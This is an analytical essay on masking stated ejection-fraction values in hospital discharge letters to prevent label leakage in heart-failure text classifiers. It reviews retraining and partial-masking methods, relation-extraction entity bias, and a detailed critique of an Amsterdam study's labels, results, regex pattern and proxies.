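If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. Several widely used measures failed this test on three large image collections.

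For discharge letters, the same reasoning supports comparing a model trained and tested on unmasked letters with one trained and tested on masked letters. Each model is tested on letters that resemble its training letters, so unfamiliar text cannot explain a difference in their scores. If the masked model does worse, the masked value held information that it could not recover from the narrative.

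However, the second model is a different model, and its score may reveal little about how the first one worked. An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining illustrates the difficulty. Each example has 16 features, given by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label is 1 if z is positive. The vector a is zero except in four places, so only four features carry the signal z. The other terms are noise. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, although the signal was still there. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining is misleading.

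But the original model did use those 12 features. The noise η is present in all 16 features and is much stronger than the signal, and a linear model fitted to all 16 uses the 12 uninformative ones to help cancel it. When they are removed, the cancellation fails. A retrained model still works because the four remaining features are enough to cancel the noise on their own. Retraining therefore shows whether a model can do without the missing input, which is useful for deciding whether to build a classifier on the narrative, but not whether a hospital's existing classifier can do without it. Finding that out requires testing the existing classifier on letters that lack the value, and dealing with the problem of unfamiliar text in some other way.

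### Retraining with text

Text also tends to repeat itself, which can hide a model's reliance on a cue. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relied on "great" and researchers mask that word, a retrained model can use "liked" and score just as well. Nobody could tell from the unchanged score whether the first model had used "great".

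Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the text in stages. It masks the most important tenth of the tokens, trains a new model, ranks the remaining tokens by their importance to that model, and masks the next tenth. A word that becomes important only after another is masked will probably be masked in the next round.

They tried the method on eight datasets. Two came from hospital records averaging more than 2,000 words, one for detecting diabetes and the other for telling acute from chronic anaemia. The diabetes records were so repetitive that one common importance measure looked no better than random choice under the original procedure. It looked clearly better than random under the recursive one.

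In a side experiment on the diabetes records, RoBERTa's F1 was 76%, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common class. Masking about 51 tokens per record in one step and retraining lowered F1 to 65%. When the researchers instead masked one token at a time and ranked the rest again after each, masking only ten tokens lowered it to 55%. Those ten tokens accounted for about two thirds of the model's advantage over the majority guess. A developer who masks one mention of the ejection fraction and retrains may likewise find that the new model relies on the next mention instead.

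Retraining can also create a new shortcut. An importance measure is usually computed for the correct label, so it picks different words in different classes. Suppose it marks "bad" as important in negative film reviews, and the program masks the word there but leaves it in positive ones ("not bad at all"). The retrained model will then learn that "bad" is a sure sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage and found that scores sometimes rose after more masking.

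The same thing would happen if a developer masked only ejection fractions below 40%. Every placeholder would mean HFrEF, and the model could learn to rely on placeholders instead of numbers. The masking program has to apply the same rule to every letter, whatever its label.

### Partial masking in training

A developer can also mask the value in some training examples and leave it in others, so that the model learns to handle both. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues did this with random tokens. They left half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they picked a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens.

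On 16 datasets, the resulting models did as well on ordinary text as models fine-tuned in the usual way, though they needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked text, they did as well as always guessing the most common label, rather than worse. In a statistical check of the network's internal activations, masked test texts also mostly resembled the training data. Researchers can therefore mask words at testing and be more confident that a drop in performance comes from the missing words. They are also measuring the model they mean to use, whereas retraining would produce a different one.

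Munoz-Farre, Rose and Cakiroglu (2022), in *sEHR-CE*, masked the text that reveals the label. They used hospital and general practice records from about 155,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and turned each person's coded entries into a sequence of short descriptions. The model had to identify who had type 2 diabetes, heart failure, breast cancer or prostate cancer. The labels came from those same entries, so the record of someone labelled as having heart failure might contain the words "heart failure".

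During training, the program treated each such description in one of three ways:

- It removed the description 80% of the time.
- It kept the description 10% of the time.
- It replaced the description with a random one from other records 10% of the time.

It always removed the description at testing. The proportions follow BERT's pre-training, which hides most of the chosen words, leaves a few unchanged and swaps a few for other words.

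The model trained this way can still learn that the words "heart failure" mean heart failure, because they appear in a tenth of the cases, but it has to use the rest of the record to fit the other nine tenths. Since most of its training records lacked the description, the test score is a fairly clean measure of how well the remaining entries predict the disease. Unlike a model trained with the description always masked, this one may still use the description when it is present.

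If a patient had several of the diseases, the program masked each one in a separate copy of the record. For a patient with diabetes and heart failure, it masked the diabetes descriptions in one copy and the heart failure descriptions in the other. The first copy still contained the words "heart failure", so the program left the heart failure label out of the penalty for that copy. Otherwise the model could have reduced the penalty just by finding the disease's name in the text.

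For heart failure, the model found 85% of the cases, compared with 78% for BEHRT, an earlier model that uses codes instead of descriptions. But Munoz-Farre and colleagues were comparing kinds of input, so the result does not show how much the partial masking contributed, or whether an 80% masking rate is better than 50% or 100%.

### Names and context in relation extraction

The closest parallel to a full comparison of value and narrative comes from relation extraction, the task of working out from a sentence how two named things are related. Given "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk", the program should report that Musk founded SpaceX. It could get this from the words "was founded by", or it could rely on a learned association between the two names and ignore the rest of the sentence. The names correspond roughly to the stated value in a clinical note, and the rest of the sentence to the narrative.

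In *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020), Peng, Gao and colleagues compared BERT on full sentences, on sentences with the names replaced by neutral markers, and on the names alone. They used three datasets of general text and one, ChemProt, about chemicals and proteins. The scores are accuracy for Wiki80 and F1 for the other three.

| Dataset | Names and context | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
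| TACRED | 0.683 | 0.570 | 0.466 |
| SemEval | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| Wiki80 | 0.913 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| ChemProt | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.463 |

On Wiki80, BERT classified 78% of examples correctly among 80 relations when given only the names from each sentence. Yet masking the names never lowered the score by more than about 0.11, and on ChemProt it made almost no difference, because the context could supply much of the same information. A cue can therefore predict the label well by itself even if always masking it causes only a small loss. This could also be true of an ejection fraction in a clinical letter if the rest of the narrative is detailed enough.

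A name also carries legitimate information, such as whether it belongs to a person or a company. When Peng and colleagues replaced each name in TACRED with its type, such as "person" or "date", BERT scored 0.686, as good as with the names themselves, so the type accounted for most of what the names had contributed. Heart failure letters have no equivalent substitution, because replacing "25%" with "a percentage" removes the value, which is the information that matters.

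To find out why masking the names hurt performance, Peng and colleagues read a sample of the TACRED sentences that BERT got wrong only when the names were masked. In 31% of them, even a human could hardly have identified the relation without the names. In another 27%, masking made the sentence ambiguous, for example by hiding whether a place was a city or a country. In the remaining 42%, the context stated the relation clearly but the model still missed it, so it had probably used a shortcut to get those sentences right when the names were visible.

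Some errors on full sentences suggest the same thing. In the training data, "Washington" appeared only in sentences about the state where someone lived. Given a sentence about a woman born in Washington state, BERT answered that she lived there.

These results depend on the dataset and the model. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, a 2020 review, made a similar comparison, and in some cases the names alone gave better results than the context alone. The review notes that people do the opposite and judge a relation mainly from what the sentence describes.

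Peng and colleagues then tried to make BERT rely more on context. Before fine-tuning, they trained it further on Wikipedia sentences to recognise pairs that expressed the same relation. They masked each name with a probability of 70%. They argued that masking every name would have left the model unprepared for the names in the fine-tuning data and kept it from learning what type of thing a name refers to.

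With the full TACRED training set, the extra round raised scores only a little, from 0.683 to 0.695 on complete sentences and from 0.570 to 0.593 on context alone. With 1% of the training set, it raised the score on complete sentences from 0.211 to 0.485. Masking should help most when there are few examples, because the model is then more likely to rely on particular names. But the extra round also gave BERT hundreds of thousands of relevant sentences, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

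Later researchers have mostly tried to weaken the influence of names without discarding them. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025) describes several such methods. One swaps names for other names, and another uses a causal model to make the classifier rely more on the context. The strongest earlier method mixes each name with similar ones. The paper's own method is probabilistic and also estimates how much the model relies on the names and how much on the context.

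The problem persists in larger models. The paper cites 2024 work in which large language models often relied on associations with particular names.

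## The Amsterdam study of Dutch discharge letters

The most direct evidence on masking an ejection fraction is in an appendix to the Amsterdam study. Torri and colleagues mainly wanted a classifier that could tell HFrEF from HFpEF, with explanations that clinicians would recognise. They compared masking arrangements, mostly on shortened letters, while choosing their training settings.

### The letters and their labels

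Amsterdam UMC has two hospitals, AMC and VUmc. Torri and colleagues included every heart failure admission to either hospital from 2015 to 2023, a total of 33,105 admissions of 16,334 patients. They selected admissions by diagnosis code and included codes for some loosely related conditions, such as hypertensive heart disease. They trained their models on AMC letters and kept the VUmc letters for external validation, a test at a hospital that supplied no training data.

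This is a fairly easy test, because the two hospitals belong to one organisation and treat similar patients. When the researchers trained a model to predict the hospital from a patient's age, sex, measurements, diagnoses and drugs, its AUC was only 0.59.

None of the letters came with a class. A program therefore assigned silver labels from three sources:

| Source of the label | Cases | Share of labels |
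|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 97 | 1% |
| Echocardiography results | 3,356 | 39% |
| Text of the discharge letter | 5,094 | 60% |

The other 19,226 of the 27,773 cases in the analysis, or 69%, got no label.

When a patient had several echocardiographic measurements, the program used the one from the most reliable technique, ranking three-dimensional methods highest. It discarded ranges wider than ten percentage points and took the lower end of the rest, so it counted a reading of 38–45% as 38% and classified the patient as HFrEF. In the letters, it searched for an ejection fraction followed by a number, and it also accepted mentions of systolic or diastolic dysfunction.

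About three in five labelled letters thus contained their own label, because it had been taken from their text. Torri and colleagues therefore masked the LVEF in the training letters, but not in the test letters.

The labelled cases are not a random sample, since a model could predict from the structured data which cases had a label, with an AUC of 0.68. Torri and colleagues argue that the selection does little harm, because the proportions of the classes closely match those among 5,000 heart failure patients from 33 countries. That is only mildly reassuring, because two groups of patients can have the same mix of classes but very different letters, and a hospital needs the classifier mainly for the letters that a simple program could not label.

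### Three hundred patients reviewed by hand

One of the researchers, Machteld Boonstra, labelled the admissions of 300 patients by hand and could not assign a class with certainty to 131 of them. Only one of the 131 clearly belonged to the middle class, HFmrEF. The remaining 169 patients, 148 with HFrEF and 21 with HFpEF, formed the gold-labelled test set.

| | Silver label HFrEF | Silver label HFpEF | No silver label |
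|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label HFrEF | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Gold label HFpEF | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Undecided | 16 | 8 | 107 |

Eighty patients have both kinds of label, and the two agree for 70 of them, or 87.5%. That sounds good, but HFrEF is so common in this group that chance alone would produce agreement of about 80%. Cohen's kappa is therefore only

(0.875 − 0.798) / (1 − 0.798) = 0.38.

A program that labelled all 80 patients HFrEF would have been right 74 times, four more than the silver labels.

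Most of the errors were in the silver HFpEF labels. Only 4 of those 12 labels were right, compared with 66 of the 68 silver HFrEF labels. With so few patients, the true share of correct HFpEF labels could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Even at 65%, about a third of the HFpEF labels used for training and external validation would be wrong.

The 89 patients with a gold label but no silver label are the most useful for studying shortcuts. The labelling program presumably found no usable value in their letters, so a separate score for this group would show how well the classifier performs without one. Torri and colleagues report a single score for all 169 patients.

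### Results by model

The researchers fine-tuned two Dutch models related to BERT. MedRoBERTa.nl was pre-trained on clinical notes, many of them from Amsterdam UMC itself, and RobBERT on general Dutch text. They also tried GEITje, a Dutch generative language model, without fine-tuning it. They prompted GEITje to answer "systolic" or "diastolic" and counted the letter as an error if it gave no valid answer in ten attempts.

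A fourth method, Aug-Linear, was meant to be easier to interpret. It breaks a letter into short phrases, uses the fine-tuned MedRoBERTa.nl to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, and combines these lists in a simple model that gives every phrase a visible weight. Before extracting the phrases, the program replaces every number in the letter with a placeholder.

The table gives the AUC of the main models. The first row is the best model that used only structured data, and the second is a simple model based on word frequencies.

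| Model | Gold labels, 169 patients | Silver labels, VUmc |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Word frequencies | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| RobBERT | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Aug-Linear | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| MedRoBERTa.nl | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The letters were more informative than the structured data, and adding the structured data to Aug-Linear did not improve it. GEITje has no AUC because it answers with a word instead of a probability. Its F1 at VUmc was 0.74, compared with 0.80 for both BERT models. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* also found that MedRoBERTa.nl and RobBERT did well on Dutch records as direct classifiers and that prompt-based classifiers consistently did worse. But GEITje dates from 2023, so its score does not show what current language models could do.

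MedRoBERTa.nl might have had an unfair advantage because its pre-training data included VUmc notes from 2017 and 2020, which may have included some of the test letters. Torri and colleagues checked this by leaving those two years out, and the AUC changed only from 0.835 to 0.839.

Every model did worse on the gold labels than at VUmc. Torri and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small sample and the greater imbalance between the classes. With only 21 HFpEF patients, the AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1. Imbalance makes an AUC noisier but does not by itself lower it. Another possible cause is that one program labelled both the training letters and the VUmc letters, so a classifier that repeats the program's mistakes does better at VUmc than on the gold labels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the structured-data model never saw the letters and its AUC fell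 furthest, from 0.76 to 0.55.

The AUCs themselves have an oddity. For the VUmc letters the paper also gives an AUC for each class, and for MedRoBERTa.nl these are 0.87 for HFrEF and 0.73 for HFpEF. If a single score ranks all the letters, the two should be equal, because an HFrEF letter that ranks above an HFpEF letter is a correct pair for both classes. For most models the overall figure turns out to be a weighted average:

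0.75 × 0.869 + 0.25 × 0.734 = 0.835.

The weights are probably the shares of the two classes. It is unclear why the class figures differ at all. These numbers are safest for comparing models within the study, and comparisons with AUCs from elsewhere call for caution.

### Masking in the first 512 tokens

The researchers chose their settings by ten-fold cross-validation on the AMC letters. They divided the letters into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. They fine-tuned only the last layer or the last three layers of each BERT model. The table gives the average AUC over the ten folds, with the standard deviation between folds in brackets.

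| Model | 512 tokens, always masked | 512 tokens, training-only masking | 512 tokens, never masked | Whole letter, training-only masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRoBERTa.nl, 1 layer | 0.622 (0.011) | 0.619 (0.025) | 0.619 (0.029) | 0.818 (0.006) |
| MedRoBERTa.nl, 3 layers | 0.637 (0.030) | 0.634 (0.027) | 0.633 (0.017) | 0.850 (0.008) |
| RobBERT, 1 layer | 0.555 (0.020) | 0.554 (0.028) | 0.554 (0.031) | 0.751 (0.005) |
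| RobBERT, 3 layers | 0.575 (0.020) | 0.589 (0.022) | 0.582 (0.022) | 0.735 (0.013) |

With letters cut to 512 tokens, masking made no visible difference. For the best model, MedRoBERTa.nl with three layers, the AUCs of the three arrangements differed by at most 0.004, while the standard deviation between folds was 0.017 to 0.030. The AUC was slightly higher with the value masked throughout than with it left in, which can only be noise.

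The experiment is noisy and could have missed a small effect. If we treat the ten folds as independent, the difference between always masking and never masking has a margin of error of about 0.02. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because the folds share most of their training letters. Leaving the value in might therefore have helped by 0.02 or 0.03, but it is unlikely to have helped by as much as 0.10.

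For RobBERT with three layers, F1 was 0.60 with the value always masked, 0.51 with training-only masking and 0.63 with no masking. The lower score is weak evidence that training-only masking does harm, because the standard deviation between folds was between 0.10 and 0.19, and AUC was highest with training-only masking. When a model is this close to chance, a small change in the threshold can move a large share of the letters from one class to the other.

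MedRoBERTa.nl's precision is high, about 0.84 in all three arrangements, in large part because of the class balance. About three quarters of the AMC letters are probably HFrEF, which is also the share the weights suggest for VUmc.

### Why masking made no difference

This result does not fit the explanation that the narrative made the value redundant, as the context did for BERT in the ChemProt sentences about chemicals and proteins. An AUC of 0.63 means the model ordered more than a third of the pairs wrongly, so the opening of the letter left plenty of room for the number to help.

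Wrong labels are not a good explanation either, because a stated value predicts the label that the program took from it, right or wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much a visible value should have helped. Suppose that in a share s of the letters of each class the model can see the value and classifies the letter correctly from it, placing those HFrEF letters at the top of the ranking and those HFpEF letters at the bottom. Let A be the AUC among the remaining letters. A random pair is then in the wrong order only if neither letter has a visible value, which happens with probability (1 − s)², and the model also misjudges the pair, which happens with probability 1 − A. So

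AUC = 1 − (1 − s)² (1 − A).

For s we can take 0.60, the share of labels that came from the text, and for A the 0.63 of the truncated letters:

AUC = 1 − 0.40² × 0.37 = 0.94.

The 60% is a rough guess. The true share could be lower because some of those labels came from phrases rather than numbers, or higher because many letters with an echocardiography label probably state a value too. Doctors may also write down the number more often when it is low. In the extreme case where only HFrEF letters state it, the AUC would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.63 = 0.85. Either result is far above the 0.633 that MedRoBERTa.nl reached without masking.

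We can also use the formula to estimate how many of the truncated letters could have shown a usable value. If 10% had, the AUC should have risen from 0.63 to 0.70, which the experiment would have detected. Noise could have hidden a rise of about 0.02 at most, which corresponds to 3% of the letters.

So either very few truncated letters contained the value, or the models failed to use it when it was there. The second could have happened because the researchers retrained only the last one or three layers, which may not be enough for a BERT model to learn that 25 and 55 mean different things after "LVEF". But learning this would have reduced the training loss a great deal, since the rest of the visible text was so uninformative.

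GEITje seems to offer a way to decide between the two, because it was not fine-tuned and so did not need to learn the rule from the training letters. On truncated letters, it had a precision of 78.20%, a recall of 42.74% and an F1 of 55.22%, both with and without masking. This is probably because the first 512 tokens rarely contain the value, so masking changed almost none of the texts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. GEITje generates text partly at random, so its scores should differ slightly in the last decimals between runs, even on identical letters. Scores that match exactly suggest that the researchers ran the model once and entered the result twice. They may have done this for a good reason, for instance because masking had left the texts unchanged, or by mistake. On the gold labels, GEITje's precision, recall and F1 are also identical to RobBERT's, which looks like a copying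 error.

GEITje also made poor use of stated values. In the main results, with the values left in the VUmc letters, it recognised 78% of the HFrEF letters and 55% of the HFpEF letters. If 60% of the letters in each class state the value, a model that read those correctly and guessed the rest at random would recognise 80% of each class. Removing the values might not affect a model that misses so many of them.

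The effect of input length is the better evidence that the value was missing. When the models received the later parts of the letters, where the echocardiography results tend to be, their AUC rose by 0.15 to 0.22. Truncation had therefore probably removed the value from most letters before any masking. An old value in the history could still fall within the first 512 tokens, but based on the calculation, this was probably rare.

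De-identification may have removed a few more values. In the letters the researchers quote, the program that hides personal details replaced some laboratory results with a date placeholder. Other fragments still show "LVEF 19%" and "EF 73%", so this is unlikely to have affected most letters.

Anyone with access to the letters could settle this quickly by running the labelling program on the first 512 tokens of each letter and counting how often it finds a value. Torri and colleagues do not report that count.

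### What changed with whole letters

The researchers split whole letters into chunks and took the highest probability from any chunk. With training-only masking in both cases, the best model's AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.850. Recall rose from 0.56 to 0.75 and precision from 0.85 to 0.89. Since the masking was the same, the gain comes from the additional text.

The simplest baseline supports the same conclusion. The model based on word frequencies ignores word order but has no length limit. It reached 0.76 in cross-validation on the AMC letters, much better than a truncated MedRoBERTa.nl.

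If a letter's score is the highest HFrEF probability in any of its pieces, one passage that suggests HFrEF can raise the score and nothing elsewhere can lower it. "LVEF 60%" in the fourth piece does not cancel a false alarm in the first. Longer letters are also more likely to produce a false alarm. If each piece of an HFpEF letter independently has a 10% chance of one, the chance for the whole letter is 19% with two pieces and 47% with six. Averaging over the pieces would avoid this but would weaken the effect of a single decisive sentence. The paper does not compare the two methods.

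The test letters still contained the ejection fraction, so it could have contributed to the AUC of 0.850. If the narrative alone gave an AUC of 0.85 and the model also read the value correctly in 60% of the letters, the formula would give 1 − 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.98. If only values in HFrEF letters helped, because of how the program combines the pieces, it would give 0.94. The actual AUC is well below both, which suggests that the model trained on masked letters made little use of the ejection fraction when it was present in the test letters.

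For comparison, the review *Implementation of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Trials* reports an AUC of 0.97 for models that identified HFrEF from discharge summaries. It notes that most of the patients had HFrEF and that the documentation was structured. We would expect a score that high from a model that can read the ejection fraction in the summary, although richer notes or patients who were easier to classify could also produce it.

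There is reason to doubt that the 0.850 came from recognising stated values, although a model that recognised the value in 60% of the HFrEF letters and did no better than a truncated one on all the others would also score 0.85. MedRoBERTa.nl had no stated values to learn from in training. More directly, Aug-Linear reached 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.81 at VUmc with every number replaced by a placeholder. The cross-validation score may be inflated, because Aug-Linear represents each phrase using a MedRoBERTa.nl that the researchers had fine-tuned on letters from the same hospital. The VUmc score does not have this problem and is only 0.03 below MedRoBERTa.nl's, so a classifier can do nearly as well without seeing any digits.

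### The missing comparison

In the study's two hospitals, whole discharge letters predict the silver labels better than structured data do. A classifier trained at one hospital without the stated value can carry over to the other. A developer whose model accepts only 512 tokens should address the letters' length before considering masking.

The same table does not show that masking is unnecessary, because the paper reports only four of the eight possible combinations of four masking arrangements and two text lengths. For whole letters, it reports only the results of masking the training data alone. The text introduces a comparison with masking in the test data only, but the table does not include it for either length.

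We therefore don't know whether MedRoBERTa.nl would have learned to look up the ejection fraction if the researchers had trained it on whole, unmasked letters. It probably would have, since the value would have been in its input and most of the labels came from the text. We also don't know how much training-only masking reduced accuracy, because a model trained with the number visible might have scored well above 0.85 on ordinary letters.

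The researchers could answer most of this by training one model on whole letters as written and another on whole letters with the value masked, then testing each model on both versions of the test letters.

Such a test would be fairer if the labels came from outside the text, as they do for the letters with an echocardiography label. The 89 patients with only a gold label would be even better, but they include just 15 HFpEF patients, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

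The paper dates from May 2025, and no later version with these results seems to have followed quickly. In January 2026, the European Commission's CORDIS page for *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Personalised Risk Assessment in Chronic Heart Failure*, a project that helped fund the study, listed no journal version among the project's publications.

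## What masking removes and what it leaves

### The search pattern

A masking program removes only the text that it recognises. Torri and colleagues masked "LVEF expressions" in the training letters, but their paper does not describe how the program found them. It does print the pattern that found LVEF values for labelling. This is a regular expression, a formula that defines which strings of characters count as a match, and it has four parts:

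- `(?:ejection fraction|ejectiefractie|(lv)?ef)` matches the name of the measurement in English or Dutch, or the abbreviations "ef" and "lvef".
- `:?\s*` allows a colon and any number of spaces, including none.
- `(?:100|\d{1,2})(?:\.\d+)?` matches 100 or a number of one or two digits, with or without decimals.
- `(?:\s*-\s*(?:100|\d{1,2})(?:\.\d+))?` allows a hyphen and a second number, for ranges.

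The table shows what the pattern matches in some invented examples if the program ignores case. The pattern as printed doesn't include that setting, so it would find nothing in "LVEF 25%". Presumably the researchers set the option separately or converted the text to lower case.

| Text | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LVEF 25% | LVEF 25 | Correct |
| LVEF 30.0-35.0% | LVEF 30.0-35.0 | Correct |
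| LVEF 30-35% | LVEF 30 | "-35%" is left over |
| EF van 35% ("EF of 35%") | Nothing | Missed |
| ejectie fractie 60% | Nothing | Missed because of the space |
| RVEF 45% | EF 45 | The right ventricle's value |
| brief 12 maart ("letter of 12 March") | ef 12 | A false LVEF of 12% |
| LVEF 2019: 55% | LVEF 20 | Half of the year |

The range in the third row fails because a question mark is missing after the last group. Adding it would make the second number's decimals optional, as the first number's already are. The failure does little harm in labelling, since the researchers also took the lower end of a range when they labelled from echocardiography results. It would do more harm in masking, because the program would remove "LVEF 30" and leave "-35%", which a network could learn to use instead.

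The pattern also requires the number to come straight after the name, so it misses the value if a word like *van* (of) or *ongeveer* (about) or an equals sign comes between them. But it accepts "ef" at the end of a longer word, so many Dutch words, including *brief* (letter), *actief* and *positief*, count as an ejection fraction when a number follows them. In the fragments the paper quotes, a de-identification program has replaced many dates with placeholders, which would prevent some false matches, but years are still there.

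The paper does not state whether the same pattern did the masking. If it did, the program removed every value it had used as a label, except for leftover parts of ranges. But a letter containing "EF van 35%" could still enter the training set with a label from the echocardiography results, which supplied 39% of the labels. The visible 35% would nearly always agree with that label, so a network could learn from such letters alone to look up the value.

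The labelling program also accepted the phrases "systolic dysfunction" and "diastolic dysfunction" unless a negation came before them. It is unclear how many labels came from these phrases and whether the researchers masked them. If they did not, those training letters still contained their own labels. "Diastolic dysfunction" is also weak evidence for HFpEF, because many patients with HFrEF have it too. The program accepted tentative wording as well, and one of the quoted fragments only calls diastolic dysfunction a possible cause of the patient's breathlessness. This may explain some of the wrong HFpEF labels among the patients reviewed by hand.

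A broader pattern would catch more values but also delete more of the narrative. Removing names, dates and other identifying details from hospital notes involves the same trade-off. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes a tool that found 94% to 99% of such details, and reports that finding more usually meant removing more ordinary text. A program may also miss more at a hospital whose doctors write differently. The detector in *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) found 88% of the identifying passages in notes of the kind it was developed for, and 77% in notes from a second institution.

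### Ways to mask a value

Mr V.'s letter contains the sentence "Echocardiography showed a dilated left ventricle and poor left ventricular function, LVEF 25%." A developer could mask the value in several ways:

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Echocardiography showed a dilated left ventricle and poor left ventricular function. |
| Placeholder | Echocardiography showed a dilated left ventricle and poor left ventricular function, LVEF VALUE. |
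| Removing the sentence | Nothing |
| Substitution | Echocardiography showed a dilated left ventricle and poor left ventricular function, LVEF 60%. |

Deletion hides the presence of a value only if the program removes the measurement's name along with the number. A leftover "LVEF" still shows that a value was there, as a placeholder would.

A placeholder shows that the letter stated a value, which can itself be a clue. Suppose doctors state the value in 70% of HFrEF letters and 50% of HFpEF letters. A model that only checks for the placeholder would have an AUC of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60, where the second term gives half credit for ties. With training-only masking, this clue disappears at testing because the test letters contain numbers instead of placeholders.

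*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an editing program that hides patients' sex. The program replaces gendered words with neutral ones where it can and blanks out the rest. It blanks out some feminine pronouns more often than masculine ones, so a blank suggests that the patient is a woman.

Removing the surrounding text takes away more clues. The three-word window that Halpern and colleagues used would leave part of the description of the heart. Removing the whole sentence would leave only Mr V.'s symptoms, the old heart attack, the drugs and the plan for a defibrillator. A wide mask is therefore a stricter test of whether a model can infer the class from indirect evidence, but it also removes findings that a hospital may want the model to use.

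Substitution can leave the true value recoverable if the false value depends on it. Duong and colleagues tested this on short case descriptions from medical exam questions, using a language model to guess each patient's sex. With the sex words in place, the model's AUC was 0.89. Blanking them out lowered this to 0.74, and neutral rewording lowered it to 0.72. Replacing each word with its opposite ("he" for "she", "wife" for "husband") gave an AUC of 0.18. Sex was still recoverable after the swap, because an AUC of 0.18 separates the sexes as well as one of 0.82 once the guesses are reversed. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

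If the program replaced every low ejection fraction in the training letters with a high one and vice versa, the classifier would learn from the labels that "LVEF 60%" indicates HFrEF. It would then apply that rule to unaltered test letters and misclassify them.

Replacing the ejection fraction with a random value, drawn in the same way for every letter, avoids this. The number is then unrelated to the label, and the training letters still look like ordinary ones. However, this produces letters in which the number contradicts the rest of the text, and training on them teaches the network to ignore the ejection fraction even when it is correct.

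When a letter contains several values, each one needs its own random draw. Posada and colleagues shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount to preserve the intervals between them. If ejection fractions were shifted this way, a fall from 55% to 25% would still be visible as a fall of 30 points.

### Proxies, from the closest to the most distant

A proxy is a cue that remains after masking and carries much of the masked information. Torri and colleagues gave two clinicians 20 letters and asked them to highlight the passages that pointed to the patient's class. The guidelines for the highlighting list many proxies, some much more closely related to the ejection fraction than others.

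The closest cues to the number are verbal judgements of how well the heart pumps, such as *slechte LV functie* (poor left ventricular function). They usually come from the same scan as the number and often appear next to it.

Named diagnoses can remain in a note after masking removes both the number and the verbal judgement. "Diastolic heart failure" in a patient's history is an older name for HFpEF. The guidelines also treat dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, as an unambiguous cause of HFrEF.

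Drugs and devices reveal the ejection fraction less directly than the number does. The guidelines mention metoprolol, which is more common in HFrEF, and combinations of drugs such as sacubitril/valsartan and spironolactone. Doctors often choose these treatments because they know the ejection fraction, so the prescription is partly a record of the measurement. Mr V.'s doctors started sacubitril/valsartan after the scan, so using it in a prediction for the evening he arrived would be leakage, just like using the number. If he had already been taking it at home, a model could legitimately use it. Some of the listed clues are also weaker than they look. The guidelines link intravenous furosemide to HFrEF, but doctors also give it to HFpEF patients who retain fluid.

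The most distant proxies are in the medical history, such as an old heart attack or long-standing high blood pressure. Even a doctor's decision to order a test can be informative. According to the guidelines, patients with HFpEF do not generally have genetic testing, so any genetic result points to HFrEF.

The structured data in Amsterdam show roughly how informative the distant proxies are. They had 20 variables, including age, sex, blood pressure, kidney function, other diseases, drugs and implanted devices, but no verbal judgements. A formula from an earlier registry study, applied unchanged, had an AUC of 0.68 or 0.69 at VUmc, depending on the cut-off for ejection fraction. Retraining it on AMC patients raised this to 0.74, and a more flexible model reached 0.76. On the small set of gold labels, however, all these models scored between 0.54 and 0.57, little better than chance. Canto,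 Uijl and colleagues (2024) conclude more optimistically, in *Simplification of a registry-based algorithm for ejection fraction prediction*, that a simple algorithm based on routine characteristics can help tell the classes apart in research data that lack the ejection fraction.

### The phrases that the Amsterdam models ranked highest

Because Aug-Linear gives every phrase a visible weight, Torri and colleagues could list its most influential phrases. They built one version with logistic regression and another with an explainable boosting machine, which can also capture nonlinear effects. The best versions used phrases of up to three words. Two clinicians, who did not know which model had produced the phrases, judged whether the top 15 for each class were relevant to it. All the researchers then decided the final verdicts together.

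| Version | Relevant phrases for HFrEF | Relevant phrases for HFpEF |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Logistic regression | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

All 15 HFrEF phrases from the boosting machine contain a form of the Dutch word for "poor" (*slecht*) or "moderate" (*matig*), so the model had mainly learned to recognise the closest proxy for the ejection fraction measurement. The top phrase is *slechte linkerventrikelfunctie ejectiefractie* (poor left ventricular function ejection fraction), and others include "dilated poor left" and "cardiomyopathy with poor". Five are variants of "poor to moderate" or "moderate to poor", so the list contains fewer than 15 separate findings.

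Some of these phrases may not describe the heart's pumping. Doctors also use "slight to moderate", which is in eighth place, to grade leaking valves. One fragment in the annotation guidelines uses it this way for a patient whose good left ventricular function suggests HFpEF. So a phrase that looks relevant in the list can still mislead the model in a particular letter.

The logistic regression relied more on medical history. Its HFrEF list includes "ticagrelor for life" and "a dotter treatment of", which refer to a drug that prevents blood clots and a procedure to open narrowed arteries. Both suggest coronary artery disease, a common cause of HFrEF. The list also includes "cardiology admission day", which may reflect the ward more than the condition of the patient's heart.

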